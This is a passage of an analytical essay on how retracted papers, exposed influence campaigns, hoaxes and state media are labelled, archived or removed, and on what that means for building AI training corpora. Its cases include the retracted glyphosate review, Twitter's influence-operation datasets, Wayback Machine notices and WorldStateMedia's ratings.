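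Keeping the text also protects readers against a bad retraction. In 2012 another journal published a study by Séralini and colleagues that reported harm in rats exposed to Roundup and genetically modified corn. Krimsky and Gillam describe internal documents in which Monsanto officials organized a campaign to get the study retracted and planned to hide the company's role. The journal's editor had a consulting agreement with Monsanto at $400 an hour. He retracted the study in 2013 because its results were inconclusive, although he had found no fraud and said the results were "not incorrect". COPE does not recognize inconclusive results as a reason to retract. Many scientists outside Monsanto had also criticized the study, so the campaign does not show that its findings were sound. But if an AI developer automatically deleted every retracted paper, a company that secretly obtained a retraction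 could also remove its critics' work from the training corpus.

### How a retraction is supposed to reach other databases

People and programs find papers in many places besides the journal's website. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), voluntary guidance from a US standards organization, therefore sets out how publishers should pass on retraction information.

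The publisher should put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title, both on the page and in the metadata that databases exchange. The colon distinguishes this label from a title that merely begins with the word "Retracted". The PDF should carry a watermark on its pages and the retraction date in a running header. The retraction notice should be free to read, have its own permanent identifier, and link to the paper, which should link back. The publisher should then notify the databases and preservation services that received the original, and these should store the new status, display it and pass it on to any services they supply.

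NISO makes the reason for a retraction a recommended rather than essential field because the law may limit what a publisher can reveal. It also found no list of reasons that all publishers agree on. A program may therefore detect that a paper was retracted but not whether the problem was invented data, plagiarism or a hidden sponsor. The reason matters because a plagiarized paper can be entirely accurate.

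### How often people and models notice

Readers often miss or ignore the label. About 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, according to *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025), a presentation by the co-chair of the group that wrote the guidance. One study behind the figure covered dentistry papers and dates from 2020, before the guidance existed, so better labels may have raised the share since. If the figure still holds, about 95% of citations to retracted papers give a language model no sign that anything is wrong.

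The three models in Thelwall's test missed more than four fifths of the retractions, but they had learned something about the rest. All three flagged the same 14 papers, when about 0.5 would be expected by chance. The details they gave were usually wrong. For example, Gemma 3 partly attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to "data fabrication", but the official notice describes problems with materials, measurements and data processing.

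When the models wrongly classified a paper as not retracted, their output often stated that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. Thelwall infers that they checked the supplied text for a label instead of using what they had learned in training. This fits the finding that they performed much better when the title included "RETRACTED:".

The models rarely made the opposite mistake. When they received the full text of unretracted papers, they claimed a retraction in about 0.1% of usable answers. Suppose a developer asked the best of the three, which recognized 18% of the retracted papers, to screen 1,000 papers, 10 of them retracted. At these rates it would find about two of the ten and wrongly flag about one of the others. It would probably do worse in practice, because Thelwall chose retracted papers that had received a lot of public attention.

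Models can't make up for a missing label by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal tested. Some of the errors that Gemma 3 and the other models reported were real but minor, and others did not exist.

Thelwall asked about a paper's status, not whether a model treats its claims as true or repeats them. He cites an earlier study, published with colleagues in 2025, which suggested that models might never take a relevant retraction into account when answering a question. We can't tell from either finding how much the glyphosate review has influenced any model.

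### Where the label gets lost

A label on the journal's website does not appear on every copy of the review. After the retraction, Kaurov did a quick Google search and found an unmarked version on a US National Institutes of Health website. NISO acknowledges that a publisher may not know where all the copies are, since authors often post their papers elsewhere.

The label can also disappear when a developer converts papers into plain text for training. Thelwall's conversion program, for example, kept each article's title, abstract and main text but dropped the acknowledgments, references, authors' names and journal name. It would delete the glyphosate review's acknowledgments, the only place where the authors thanked Monsanto. The table shows what would probably happen to each part of a retraction label in such a conversion. These are inferences from how text extraction works, not measurements.

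| Part of the label | Likely result in the training text |
|---|---|
| "RETRACTED:" before the title | Survives if the developer downloads the updated version and keeps the title |
| Watermark across PDF pages | Disappears if it is an image; may be mixed into sentences if it is text |
| Date in a running header | Often disappears, because cleaning programs remove repeated headers |
| Link to the notice | Disappears with the metadata |
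| The notice itself | May enter the corpus as a separate document, far from the paper |

The glyphosate review filled 49 journal pages. If a developer splits it into shorter passages for training or retrieval, only the passage with the title will carry the label.

Other documents also restate the review's claims in different words. The Canadian Forest Service's answer about cancer does this, and nobody retracts a government leaflet when a journal retracts its source. COPE says that papers that relied on a retracted one may need correction, and NISO suggests informing those responsible for closely related work where feasible. Wikipedia can respond faster, and Kaurov says that citations of the review there have declined since the retraction.

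### What a machine-readable notice can repair

A developer could use the metadata that NISO recommends to restore labels that the conversion removed. Most journal articles have a permanent identifier called a DOI. Before training, a program could compare the DOIs in the corpus with a list of retracted ones, then add the status and the reason to the top of every passage from a matching paper. For copies without a DOI, such as one on an author's website, the program could search for the title or long stretches of the text. The developer could instead use the same list to exclude or down-weight the papers.

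Labels added this way would be most useful in retrieval. As with source tags, a model trained on a labeled paper might still absorb its claims.

The list would also help find papers that cite a retracted work, because their references usually contain its DOI. A program could flag the sentences around each citation for closer checking. It should not label them all as unreliable, since some may criticize the retracted paper or cite other evidence for the same point. The search would miss a web page that repeats the review's conclusion without naming the review.

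Retraction lists include a paper only after an editor retracts it, so for more than eight years after the emails became public, a developer who relied on them would have treated the glyphosate review as an ordinary paper. An expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem before an editor decides, could have shortened that period. Three other glyphosate papers with Williams among their authors received one in 2018, along with corrections about their ties to Monsanto. But an expression of concern is easier to lose in a training corpus than a retraction is, because journals generally leave the paper's title and PDF unchanged when they issue one, according to NISO.

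The EPA's conduct suggests how much a formal retraction can matter. After the journal retracted the review, an agency spokesman said the EPA's next assessment of glyphosate would not rely on it, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). Yet the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote an influential 2013 paper on glyphosate, and it kept relying on that paper without telling the public, according to an internal memo obtained by Mother Jones and summarized in SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026).

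In June 2026 a publisher was investigating two more glyphosate papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Their authors deny that Monsanto ghostwrote the papers. A developer could label the papers with both the allegation and the denial, then update the label when the investigation ends.

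## Archives that kept exposed influence campaigns on view

Journals keep retracted papers online partly because later papers cite them. Few writers need to cite a fake news site or a troll's posts, so keeping those requires a different justification. The Internet Archive, Twitter and Wikipedia each kept some deceptive material after it was exposed, but they differed in what they removed and who could read the rest.

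| Archive | What it removed | What it kept | Who can see it | What the label states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Nothing, in the cases it described | A dated copy of the page | Anyone | Who disputed or took down the page, with a link |
| Twitter | The accounts and their posts, from the live service | Posts, images and profile details, in datasets | Anyone, with small accounts' names hidden; approved researchers, with all names | The country Twitter held responsible |
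| Wikipedia, false passage in a real article | The passage, from the current version | Earlier versions of the article | Anyone | Often only an editor's short note on the change |
| Wikipedia, wholly invented article | The article and its public history | A hidden copy, and sometimes a public one marked as a hoax | Administrators; anyone, if there is a public copy | That the article was a hoax, and how long it lasted |

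### Notices in the Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, saves dated copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people used these copies to get around moderation. *Covid hoaxes are using a loophole to stay alive* (Donovan, 2020) describes a misleading post that the publishing platform Medium took down. The original had received 6,000 interactions and 1,200 shares on Facebook, while the archived copy received 1.6 million interactions and 310,000 shares. Removing the original did not stop the spread, but the comparison doesn't show how far the post would have spread if Medium had left it up, because the removal cut the original's count short.

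The Wayback Machine soon showed a yellow notice above its copy of that post. According to Input, the notice said that Medium had found a violation of its content policy and that a page's presence in the archive "should not be seen as an endorsement of its content". Donovan's figures predate the report of the notice, so they can't show whether it slowed the sharing.

In October 2020 the library announced that it was adding such notices more widely. Internet Archive's *Fact Checks and Context for Wayback Machine Pages* (2020) gives three examples, only one of them clearly a covert influence document. Researchers at Graphika, a social media analysis company, had found that this page was part of a disinformation campaign, and the notice linked to their report. Gizmodo's *Even the Wayback Machine Is Adding Fact-Checking Labels Now* identifies the campaign as Russian. The second example was the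 Medium post.

The third notice, on a page of CNN coverage, linked to a review by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which had rated a claim by Donald Trump "mostly false". The label applied to the claim CNN had reported, not to CNN's honesty. A developer who treated every notice as a verdict on the whole page would exclude or down-weight ordinary journalism.

The collection behind the notices has since grown. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* offers a searchable set of fact-checks from 848 organizations in 74 languages, along with 49,105 retracted papers. A developer could look up documents there before training on them. But fact-checkers usually judge whether a claim is true, so they would often miss an accurate article with a hidden sponsor.

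The notice sits outside the archived page, so the original stays intact but the notice is easy to lose. The Wayback Machine can deliver a page's file as originally captured, without the display it adds for readers, so a developer who collected those files would get the propaganda without the notice.

### What Twitter published and what researchers learned

Twitter deleted the accounts it linked to state-backed operations and published what they had posted. The first release, in October 2018, covered 3,841 accounts affiliated with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that impersonated Americans online, and 770 accounts that may have been run from Iran. It contained more than 10 million tweets, some from as early as 2009. By the end of 2021, Twitter had released 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million tweets in total.

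In the public version, Twitter hid the names and ID numbers of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers. The company, now called X, says it did this because some of these accounts might have been genuine or hacked. It did not redact the posts themselves, but it left out any that had already been deleted, so the archive may lack posts the operators erased before Twitter caught them.

Early analysis found that the Russian agency, best known abroad for interfering in American politics, had posted far more in Russian than in English, especially when Russia was fighting in Ukraine in late 2014 and early 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran* (2018). DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* concluded that both the Russian and Iranian operations had changed their content through trial and error, and that neither seemed to have had much influence on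 public debate outside the United States.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked surveys of 1,496 American users to the posts that appeared in their timelines before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and users who identified as strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the election campaign, users had an average of 4 Russian posts a day in their timelines, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. The study covers only Twitter and can't rule out effects beyond individual opinions, such as on news coverage.

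Later datasets showed the same pattern. Six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes. DiResta, who worked on that analysis at the Stanford Internet Observatory, concludes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". The observatory, a research center, published more than 70 studies of such networks between 2019 and 2024.

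This lesson applies to human readers but not to language models. People mostly see posts that others share, but training gives a tweet with no likes as much weight as a popular one unless the developer filters by popularity. A campaign that failed with the public could still add hundreds of thousands of documents to a model's training data.

A developer using Twitter's labels to exclude such a campaign could identify its accounts but not its individual posts. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, point out that the datasets include everything an account posted, even before it joined a campaign. If an operator took over a hacked account, the real owner's old posts are included too.

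The archive contained campaign posts but no ordinary posts to compare them with, so Seckin and colleagues also built a comparison group. For 26 of the campaigns, they found other accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days, and collected up to 100 of each account's posts from those days. This gave them over 13 million posts from 303,000 accounts. The comparison group may contain spammers whom nobody has caught, and a detector that correctly flagged one of them would appear to have made a mistake.

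### How the program ended

In early 2022 Twitter stopped releasing datasets to the public and began sharing them with a group of approved researchers, who could see all account names. By October 27, 2022, when Elon Musk took over the company, Twitter had accepted about 50 researchers and was preparing at least a dozen new datasets. *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* (Dang, 2023) reports that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who ran the program then left. By January 2023 two members of the group had received no data for at least two months, though they could still use the older data. X's website still offers the public datasets for download.

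X has since announced removals in much less detail. In August 2026 it reported finding about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). DiResta complains that X did not explain what the other 199,800 accounts had done or whether anyone had read their posts, and that politicians were already presenting all 200,000 as opponents of data centers. In October X suspended another 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, but it did not give a figure for each country (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*).

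Outsiders can still do some of this research without the datasets. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University studied 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign spread on X. For each story, they counted how many posts about Zelenskyy also contained a distinctive word, such as "Cartier" for a story about his wife's jewelry. They told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that a story made up an average of 8% of all posts about him in the week after it appeared. The method relies mainly on counts and works for known stories that have a distinctive word. It would not give a developer a list of the planted posts.

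### Wikipedia's hoaxes

Wikipedia's treatment of hoaxes is useful here because it combines deletion and labeling, although many hoaxes are jokes without a hidden sponsor and so are not covert influence documents. When someone adds a false sentence to a real article, an editor removes it, but the earlier version stays in the article's public history. If the whole article is invented, an administrator usually deletes the page, which hides its history from the public, though administrators can still read and restore it.

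Wikipedia also publishes a list of past hoaxes with their start and end dates. One listed article, "Jar'Edo Wens", described an invented Australian Aboriginal god in two sentences and stayed up from May 2005 to March 2015. For some entries, the list links to a saved copy of the article labeled as a hoax. A developer who trained on a 2010 copy of Wikipedia would have the "Jar'Edo Wens" article without a label, while one who used the live encyclopedia today would not have it.

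A longer deception came to light on the Chinese Wikipedia in 2022. An editor called Zhemao had spent a decade writing more than 200 connected articles on invented events in medieval Russian history, while posing as a scholar of the subject and using extra accounts. The articles supported one another, so a reader who compared them would have found agreement. Keeping the full text of such a set, rather than only a list of titles, helps investigators see how the articles fit together.

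Wikipedia's deletion of hoaxes has made them harder to study. Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes* describes a study of all the hoaxes ever identified on the English Wikipedia, as well as articles that editors had wrongly suspected. The researchers could read most of the deleted articles only under a non-disclosure agreement, so they couldn't publish their full dataset. They published 64 long-lived, widely read hoaxes that other websites had copied, each paired with a genuine article created on the same day. Anyone who wants to check the larger study has to rely on this sample or obtain the same access.

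### Why archivists keep deceptive records

Archivists have professional rules against destroying a record because of what it reveals. The International Council on Archives' 1996 Code of Ethics requires them to protect the integrity of archival material so that it remains reliable evidence of the past, and to resist pressure to manipulate evidence. The Society of American Archivists' code forbids them to willfully alter or destroy records to conceal facts, and requires them to document any action that may change a record. Placing a notice beside an unaltered page is consistent with both codes. Neither code requires an archive to keep everything, and under both, archivists should respect privacy.

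Deceptive records can also be evidence against the people who made them. Dang reports that Stanford researchers used Twitter's data to study accounts that promoted India's military activities in Kashmir and American-linked accounts that spread pro-Western messages. If Twitter had only deleted the accounts, the public would have had to rely on the company's summary, and the governments involved could have denied the campaigns more easily.

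An archive also lets people correct mistaken attributions. Twitter first linked 228 accounts to Russia, but later decided they more likely came from Venezuela. DiResta writes that a platform's technical records may show which country an account operated from but not who ran it, and that outside evidence sometimes failed to support a platform's conclusion. Someone wrongly accused of running a propaganda account also needs the posts to prove the accusation wrong.

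The last reason for keeping campaigns on view is to let researchers study how they work. Harrison (2020), in *Future historians will need access to coronavirus misinformation*, describes a concern that platforms were leaving gaps in the historical record by erasing posts that blamed the pandemic on 5G phone networks. Even Donovan, who documented the harm that archived copies did, writes that the research would have been impossible without them. Küpfer (2024) notes that Twitter's rules prohibit collecting removed tweets and restrict publishing them with academic papers, which can prevent others from repeating a study.

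### The case for deletion

An archive can help a campaign spread. The Wayback Machine gave the Medium post a stable address after Medium took it down, and the archived copy reached far more people than the original. A notice on the copy may not help someone who sees only a headline or a screenshot. Even a short period of extra circulation can matter for a health hoax because, as Donovan points out, people change their behavior quickly on medical advice.

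Archived campaigns can also harm people who had no part in them. Twitter hid the names of small accounts but not the names mentioned in posts. If a troll falsely accused a private citizen of a crime, the post is still in the dataset, and a label giving the troll's nationality does not show that the accusation is false.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets such people demand that an organization erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for example when it no longer needs the data. The article makes exceptions for freedom of expression, and for public-interest archiving and research if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. Only individuals have this right, so a state or company that sponsored a campaign can't use it to hide its role, though an employee who wrote the posts might try to use it.

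Courts have protected people named in old news reports without having the reports destroyed. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Google could have to remove links to an old newspaper notice about a Spanish man's debts from searches for his name, while the notice stayed on the newspaper's website. In 2023, in *Hurbain v. Belgium*, the European Court of Human Rights upheld an order for the newspaper Le Soir to remove a driver's name from the online version of a 1994 article about a fatal accident. Both reports were accurate, so a private person named in a planted falsehood would seem to have a stronger claim. An archive could usually meet that claim by hiding the name.

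Such compromises are not possible for some material. Developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5 billion image links and captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that appeared to lead to child sexual abuse images, 1,008 of which outside organizations had confirmed. LAION, the German nonprofit that made the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups. Some of those links were probably already dead.

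Deleting the images of child sexual abuse was clearly right. Each image records a crime against a child, each new copy harms that child again, and possessing one is a crime in many countries. A label would change none of this. Most of the harm from a planted article comes from readers believing it or not knowing its source, and a label can address both.

Even in this case, child protection groups keep fingerprints of known images so that others can find and remove copies. As with removals from Common Crawl, the withdrawal did not affect copies already downloaded or models already trained. Thiel therefore recommended that developers stop distributing, where feasible, models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards.

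### Does a reason to archive a document justify training on it?

Most reasons for keeping an archive copy do not require training a model on it. Developers already filter duplicates, spam and much else out of training corpora. Leaving out a planted article as well doesn't falsify the historical record if an archive still has the article and the developer records the omission. The corpus used to train a released model, however, may become evidence of why the model behaves as it does. A developer can keep that corpus unchanged for auditors and use a cleaned copy for the next model.

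Training also preserves evidence poorly. An investigator needs the exact wording, date and account, but a model may reword the text and omit the date and account. An archive is also much easier to correct. Twitter could move 228 accounts from Russia to Venezuela by changing a label, whereas a model trained with the tag "Russian operation" would keep what it had learned until someone retrained it. Developers may exclude documents by mistake, which is a good reason to keep them so they can be restored in a later training run.

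Only research on how campaigns work can require training a model on the archived posts. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023) used Twitter's archive with language models to identify campaigns, and *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) used it to evaluate methods for detecting coordinated accounts. But a detector can be separate from the models that answer the public's questions. A general chatbot can learn about the Internet Research Agency from researchers' reports, which quote the posts and identify their sponsor. It can also retrieve the original posts, with their labels, when a user asks what the agency wrote.

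A developer might still want to include some of the posts in a general model's training data with zero loss weight, as Wang and colleagues did with offensive comments, but nobody has shown that this helps a model recognize covert influence.

The objections to archiving apply more strongly to training. Visitors to the Wayback Machine choose to view an old page and can see the notice above it, but someone who asks a chatbot about Ukraine may receive a claim from the same page without a date, source or warning. It is also much harder to erase a person's name from a model's weights than from a file.

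Using archives as training data can reduce what they preserve. By April 2026, 241 websites were refusing the Internet Archive's crawler, mainly because publishers feared that AI companies would train on the copies, according to Fortune (2026). By June, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). In response, the Internet Archive quotes the writer Mike Masnick, who argues that blocking it will not stop AI training but will make parts of the journalistic record disappear. Publishers would have less reason to block the crawler if they could trust that archived copies would stay out of training, and fewer blocks would leave investigators with more honest reporting to compare a campaign against.

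### Restricted access as a middle course

An archive can keep sensitive material and show it only to people with a good reason to see it. Twitter did this with account names, and Wikipedia gave the Stanford researchers access to deleted hoaxes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, offers its large collection of fact-checks to verified researchers. Restricting access reduces both the spread of a campaign and the exposure of people named in it, while preserving the evidence.

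The usefulness of these archives for cleaning training data depends on their terms of access. X requires members of its research group to work at a university, newsroom, nonprofit or civil society organization and to use the data for noncommercial research. People who work mainly in industry or government can't join. A commercial AI developer therefore can't use the full datasets to clean its corpus. Under X's developer terms, it can match the text of the public datasets against its own documents, but it can't search for the smaller accounts by name.

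Anyone can download Seckin and colleagues' copy without approval because it hides more information. They replaced account names, post IDs and web addresses with hashes, including those in the text of posts. This protects users, but it also prevents developers from seeing which websites a campaign linked to. Those sites may contain the longer articles that are more likely to enter a training corpus.

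A developer could submit passages from its corpus to an archive, which would report which ones matched an exposed campaign without releasing the campaign's full text or the names in it. Child protection groups already help companies find known abuse images in a similar way. For text, the service would have to compare the passages themselves, because fingerprints miss near-copies.

Such a service would also need more than one custodian. Twitter controlled the data, the labels and the list of approved researchers, so new datasets stopped when the company lost interest. The older campaigns remain easier to study partly because others hold copies. Seckin and colleagues deposited theirs in a public research repository, and ASPI, an Australian think tank, summarizes Twitter's datasets by country on its website.

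## Who decides on the label: a dataset of state media from 136 countries

Twitter labeled accounts one campaign at a time, using evidence it mostly did not publish. A developer with billions of web pages needs labels that cover whole publishers and will probably have to get them from someone else. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* shows how this works with WorldStateMedia, a dataset that labels 118 million pages from state media by how much a government controls the publisher. Most of these publishers are openly state-run, so few of the pages are likely to be covert influence documents, but labels for hidden sponsors would raise the same problems.

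### How a page gets its label

The labels come from State Media Monitor, a research project that rates state and public media every year. In *The State Media Matrix*, the project bases its ratings on who funds an outlet, who owns or runs it, and who controls its coverage. WorldStateMedia keeps all seven of the project's categories, but most of the analysis reduces them to two.

| Category | What it means | Simplified label |
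|---|---|---|
| State Controlled | The government funds and runs the outlet and controls its coverage | Controlled |
| Captured Public | The government owns or manages the outlet and uses that power to shape coverage | Controlled |
| Captured Private | The owner is private, but people linked to the government control coverage | Controlled |
| Independent State Funded and Managed | The government funds and manages the outlet but does not directly interfere in coverage | Independent |
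| Independent State Funded | The outlet depends on state money but runs itself | Independent |
| Independent State Managed | The state owns or governs the outlet, but most of its money comes from elsewhere | Independent |
| Independent Public | Rules on funding and governance protect the outlet from the government | Independent |

Captured private media come closest to covert influence, because readers see a private owner but not the government behind it. State Media Monitor calls this the hardest category to document, since officials gain control over long periods and through many intermediaries. It cites reports that Hungary's government controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation without officially owning them.

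*Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025) describes the evidence behind the 2025 ratings, including 363 interviews with journalists and local experts. The strongest evidence of editorial control is a law or official statement that makes an outlet a propaganda organ. Press coverage, academic studies and nonprofit reports rank next, followed by interviews and investigative reporting. A government that hides its control won't have put it into law, so ratings of its outlets have to rest on weaker evidence.

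State Media Monitor lists each company's channels and newspapers but not all their web addresses. The dataset's researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to suggest the addresses, then checked each one by hand and searched for a replacement if it was wrong. This gave them 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets. They extracted every page on those sites from FineWeb, an English training corpus with crawls from mid-2013 to mid-2025, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages up to mid-2024. They gave each page the rating its publisher had in 2025.

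The label therefore describes the publisher, not the article. The dataset's sample entries include a South African story about a singer's new album and a Qatari one about English soccer, and all pages from both countries count as controlled. The label also doesn't help a reader choose between conflicting accounts. Russian state outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia "annexed" it, but all of Russia's English pages and 97.9% of Ukraine's have the same simplified label.

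### What the labels revealed about training data

Among state media pages in the English crawls, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the increase came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets barely changed. In late 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled ones changed far less. The researchers attribute this to publishers blocking web crawlers.

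The second jump did not require any new propaganda. Suppose a crawl has 60 controlled pages and 40 independent ones. If blocking reduces the independent pages to 5, the controlled share rises from 60% to 92%. State media's share of all English pages also fell, from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying that share by the controlled share for each year shows that controlled outlets supplied about 0.14% of English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, a much smaller change than the rise to 93% suggests.

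State media make up a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, or roughly 30,000 of 166,000. Of those state media pages, 58.5% came from controlled outlets, none came from independent ones, and the rest came from outlets with no rating. A developer who excluded only the controlled pages would lose about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages. A high share doesn't always mean government control, though. State media supplied 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and all of those came from independent outlets.

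Missing ratings can be misleading too. Only 9.6% of Cambodia's million or so English pages are rated controlled. A filter that dropped those pages would keep the other 90%, even though none of them come from a publisher rated independent.

Labels can also help a retrieval system balance its sources. The researchers asked four older models, including GPT-4o, in several languages which country various disputed territories belonged to. The answers were more consistent across languages when the system retrieved articles from the state media of every country claiming a territory than when it used only state media from the country whose language the question was in. But these answers agreed least with Wikipedia, so mixing several governments' claims did not make the models more accurate.

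### When the label changes and the articles don't

The US Agency for Global Media runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. State Media Monitor rated the agency Independent State Funded and Managed from 2022 to 2024 and State Controlled from 2025. Under the 2025 rating, 41.7% of American pages in the English part of the dataset count as independent, whereas all of them would have under the earlier rating. The difference is about 9 million pages, counting repeat crawls of the same article. Nearly all the crawls took place before the events that led to the new rating.

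State Media Monitor keeps revising its entry on the agency, *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), and its reasons for the rating have changed as well. In June 2026 it mainly cited President Trump's order to dismantle the agency, the political appointees who ran it, frozen funding and mass staff leave. By October it was relying on reported interference in Voice of America's journalism, and both pieces of evidence for this are newer than the rating. NPR reported in January 2026 that an executive had urged editors at the Persian service not to book guests who might criticize Trump. In March four journalists sued, alleging that managers had suppressed coverage, and the government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

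The October entry also limits the rating to the broadcasters the agency runs itself. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia are separate nonprofits, and State Media Monitor now says they need their own assessments, but WorldStateMedia gives their websites the parent agency's rating. A developer who had stored only the words "State Controlled" could not tell that the reasons or the scope had changed.

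The opposite error appears in the Polish data. The dataset counts 95% of Poland's 2.34 million pages in FineWeb-2 as independent and none as controlled. But FineWeb-2 ends in mid-2024, and State Media Monitor's *Polish Television (TVP)* lists the public broadcaster as State Controlled from 2022 to 2024. Reporters Without Borders described Polish public media under the former Law and Justice government as propaganda mouthpieces. A new government replaced TVP's managers in December 2023, and State Media Monitor moved TVP, Polish Radio and the national news agency to an independent category in 2025.

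Even the current rating is open to dispute. Poland's broadcasting regulator studied six TVP current affairs programs and classed 71% of their coverage of the opposition as negative and accusatory, but the European Commission found that biased content in public media had decreased. The regulator's impartiality is contested, and both chambers of parliament rejected its annual report. State Media Monitor kept TVP in the independent category but marked the rating as provisional, which the category name alone does not show.

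Several other outlets moved between the controlled and independent categories in 2025. Dragomir and Jasin report upgrades for Japan's NHK and two Indonesian broadcasters, and downgrades for Greece's news agency and two regional broadcasters in Spain. Such changes can reverse the result for one country but hardly affect the overall trend. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share of English state media pages would have risen from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%. The dataset's researchers acknowledge the problem and plan to apply historical ratings to the older crawls.

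### What a label should record

A usable provenance label should give, as well as a category, the finding, who made it, the evidence, the period the finding describes, and the dates of the original decision and any revisions. The table shows what this might look like for one article.

| What to record | Entry for a 2014 article on Voice of America's website |
|---|---|
| Finding | Publisher rated State Controlled; nobody has assessed the article |
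| Who made it | State Media Monitor rated the agency; the dataset's researchers matched the website to it |
| Evidence | The March 2025 order to shrink the agency; NPR's January 2026 report; a pending lawsuit |
| Period described | From 2025; the entry gives no rating before 2022 |
| Date and revisions | Independent State Funded and Managed until 2024; State Controlled since August 2025; reasons and scope changed by October 2026 |

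With this record, a developer could see that the finding does not apply to a 2014 article. The label needs both a period and a decision date because ratings lag behind events. TVP had new managers from December 2023 but kept its State Controlled rating through 2024, so even a label matched to the year of publication could be wrong for an article from spring 2024.

Naming who did each step helps people correct mistakes. If the researchers matched a website to the wrong company, they would have to fix it, and disputes about editorial control would go to State Media Monitor. The developer should also keep old versions of the label, since an auditor may need to know which one applied when a model was trained.

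A label for a covert influence document should also name the suspected sponsor and include any denial. A separate field should record whether the document's claims are true.

### The case against official labels

A label can be accurate as defined and still mislead people who don't know the definition. The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). In 1983, the US Justice Department told the National Film Board of Canada that three of its films on nuclear war and acid rain, one of which won an Oscar, were "political propaganda". The Foreign Agents Registration Act used this term for material meant to influence Americans about a foreign country's interests or US foreign policy, even if it was entirely accurate.

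The law required distributors to attach a notice naming themselves and the foreign government they represented, with a statement that registration did not mean the US government approved of the film. The notice did not contain the word "propaganda". Barry Keene, a California state senator who wanted to show the films, sued over the term. In a poll he submitted, 49.1% of people said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown three foreign films that the department classed as political propaganda.

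The court ruled against Keene five to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that Congress had defined the term neutrally and had not stopped anyone from showing the films. He added that Keene could tell audiences why he agreed with the films, and that hiding the classification would keep information from the public. Stevens found no evidence that the term had reduced the distribution of a significant number of foreign films, although his opinion cites another case in which potential customers had turned down one of these three films.

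Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the dissenters, argued that the court should consider how people understood the word, not how Congress defined it. He wrote that an official classification carried the government's authority and made viewers less likely to believe the film. It also did little to inform them, because the department let exhibitors like Keene remove the notice. Keene called the ruling a "severe blow to the First Amendment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices See No Threat of Censorship to Foreign Ideas*.

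Blackmun had the better argument about the word's effect, though the poll did not test a neutral term. Stevens was right that viewers are better informed if they know who made a film. A label can address both points by naming the source without using the loaded term. Blackmun wrote that the law could achieve its purpose this way, and the Justice Department had told Congress it would support a more neutral term, such as "political advocacy".

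The ruling settles only what the US Constitution allows Congress to write, so a private developer can't use it to judge which labels are wise. The film board had also been openly registered as a foreign agent since 1947. When a sponsor hides, however, someone else has to identify it and may get it wrong, so the evidence behind the label matters more.

Librarians have long distinguished labels by their purpose. The American Library Association's *Labeling Systems* accepts neutral labels that help people find material, but calls labeling that tries to prejudice attitudes "a censor's tool". In 2025, the association merged this statement with its policy on ratings. The resulting *Labeling and Rating Systems* extends the warning to well-intentioned labels. It also objects that prejudicial labeling assumes people need guidance on which ideas to explore.

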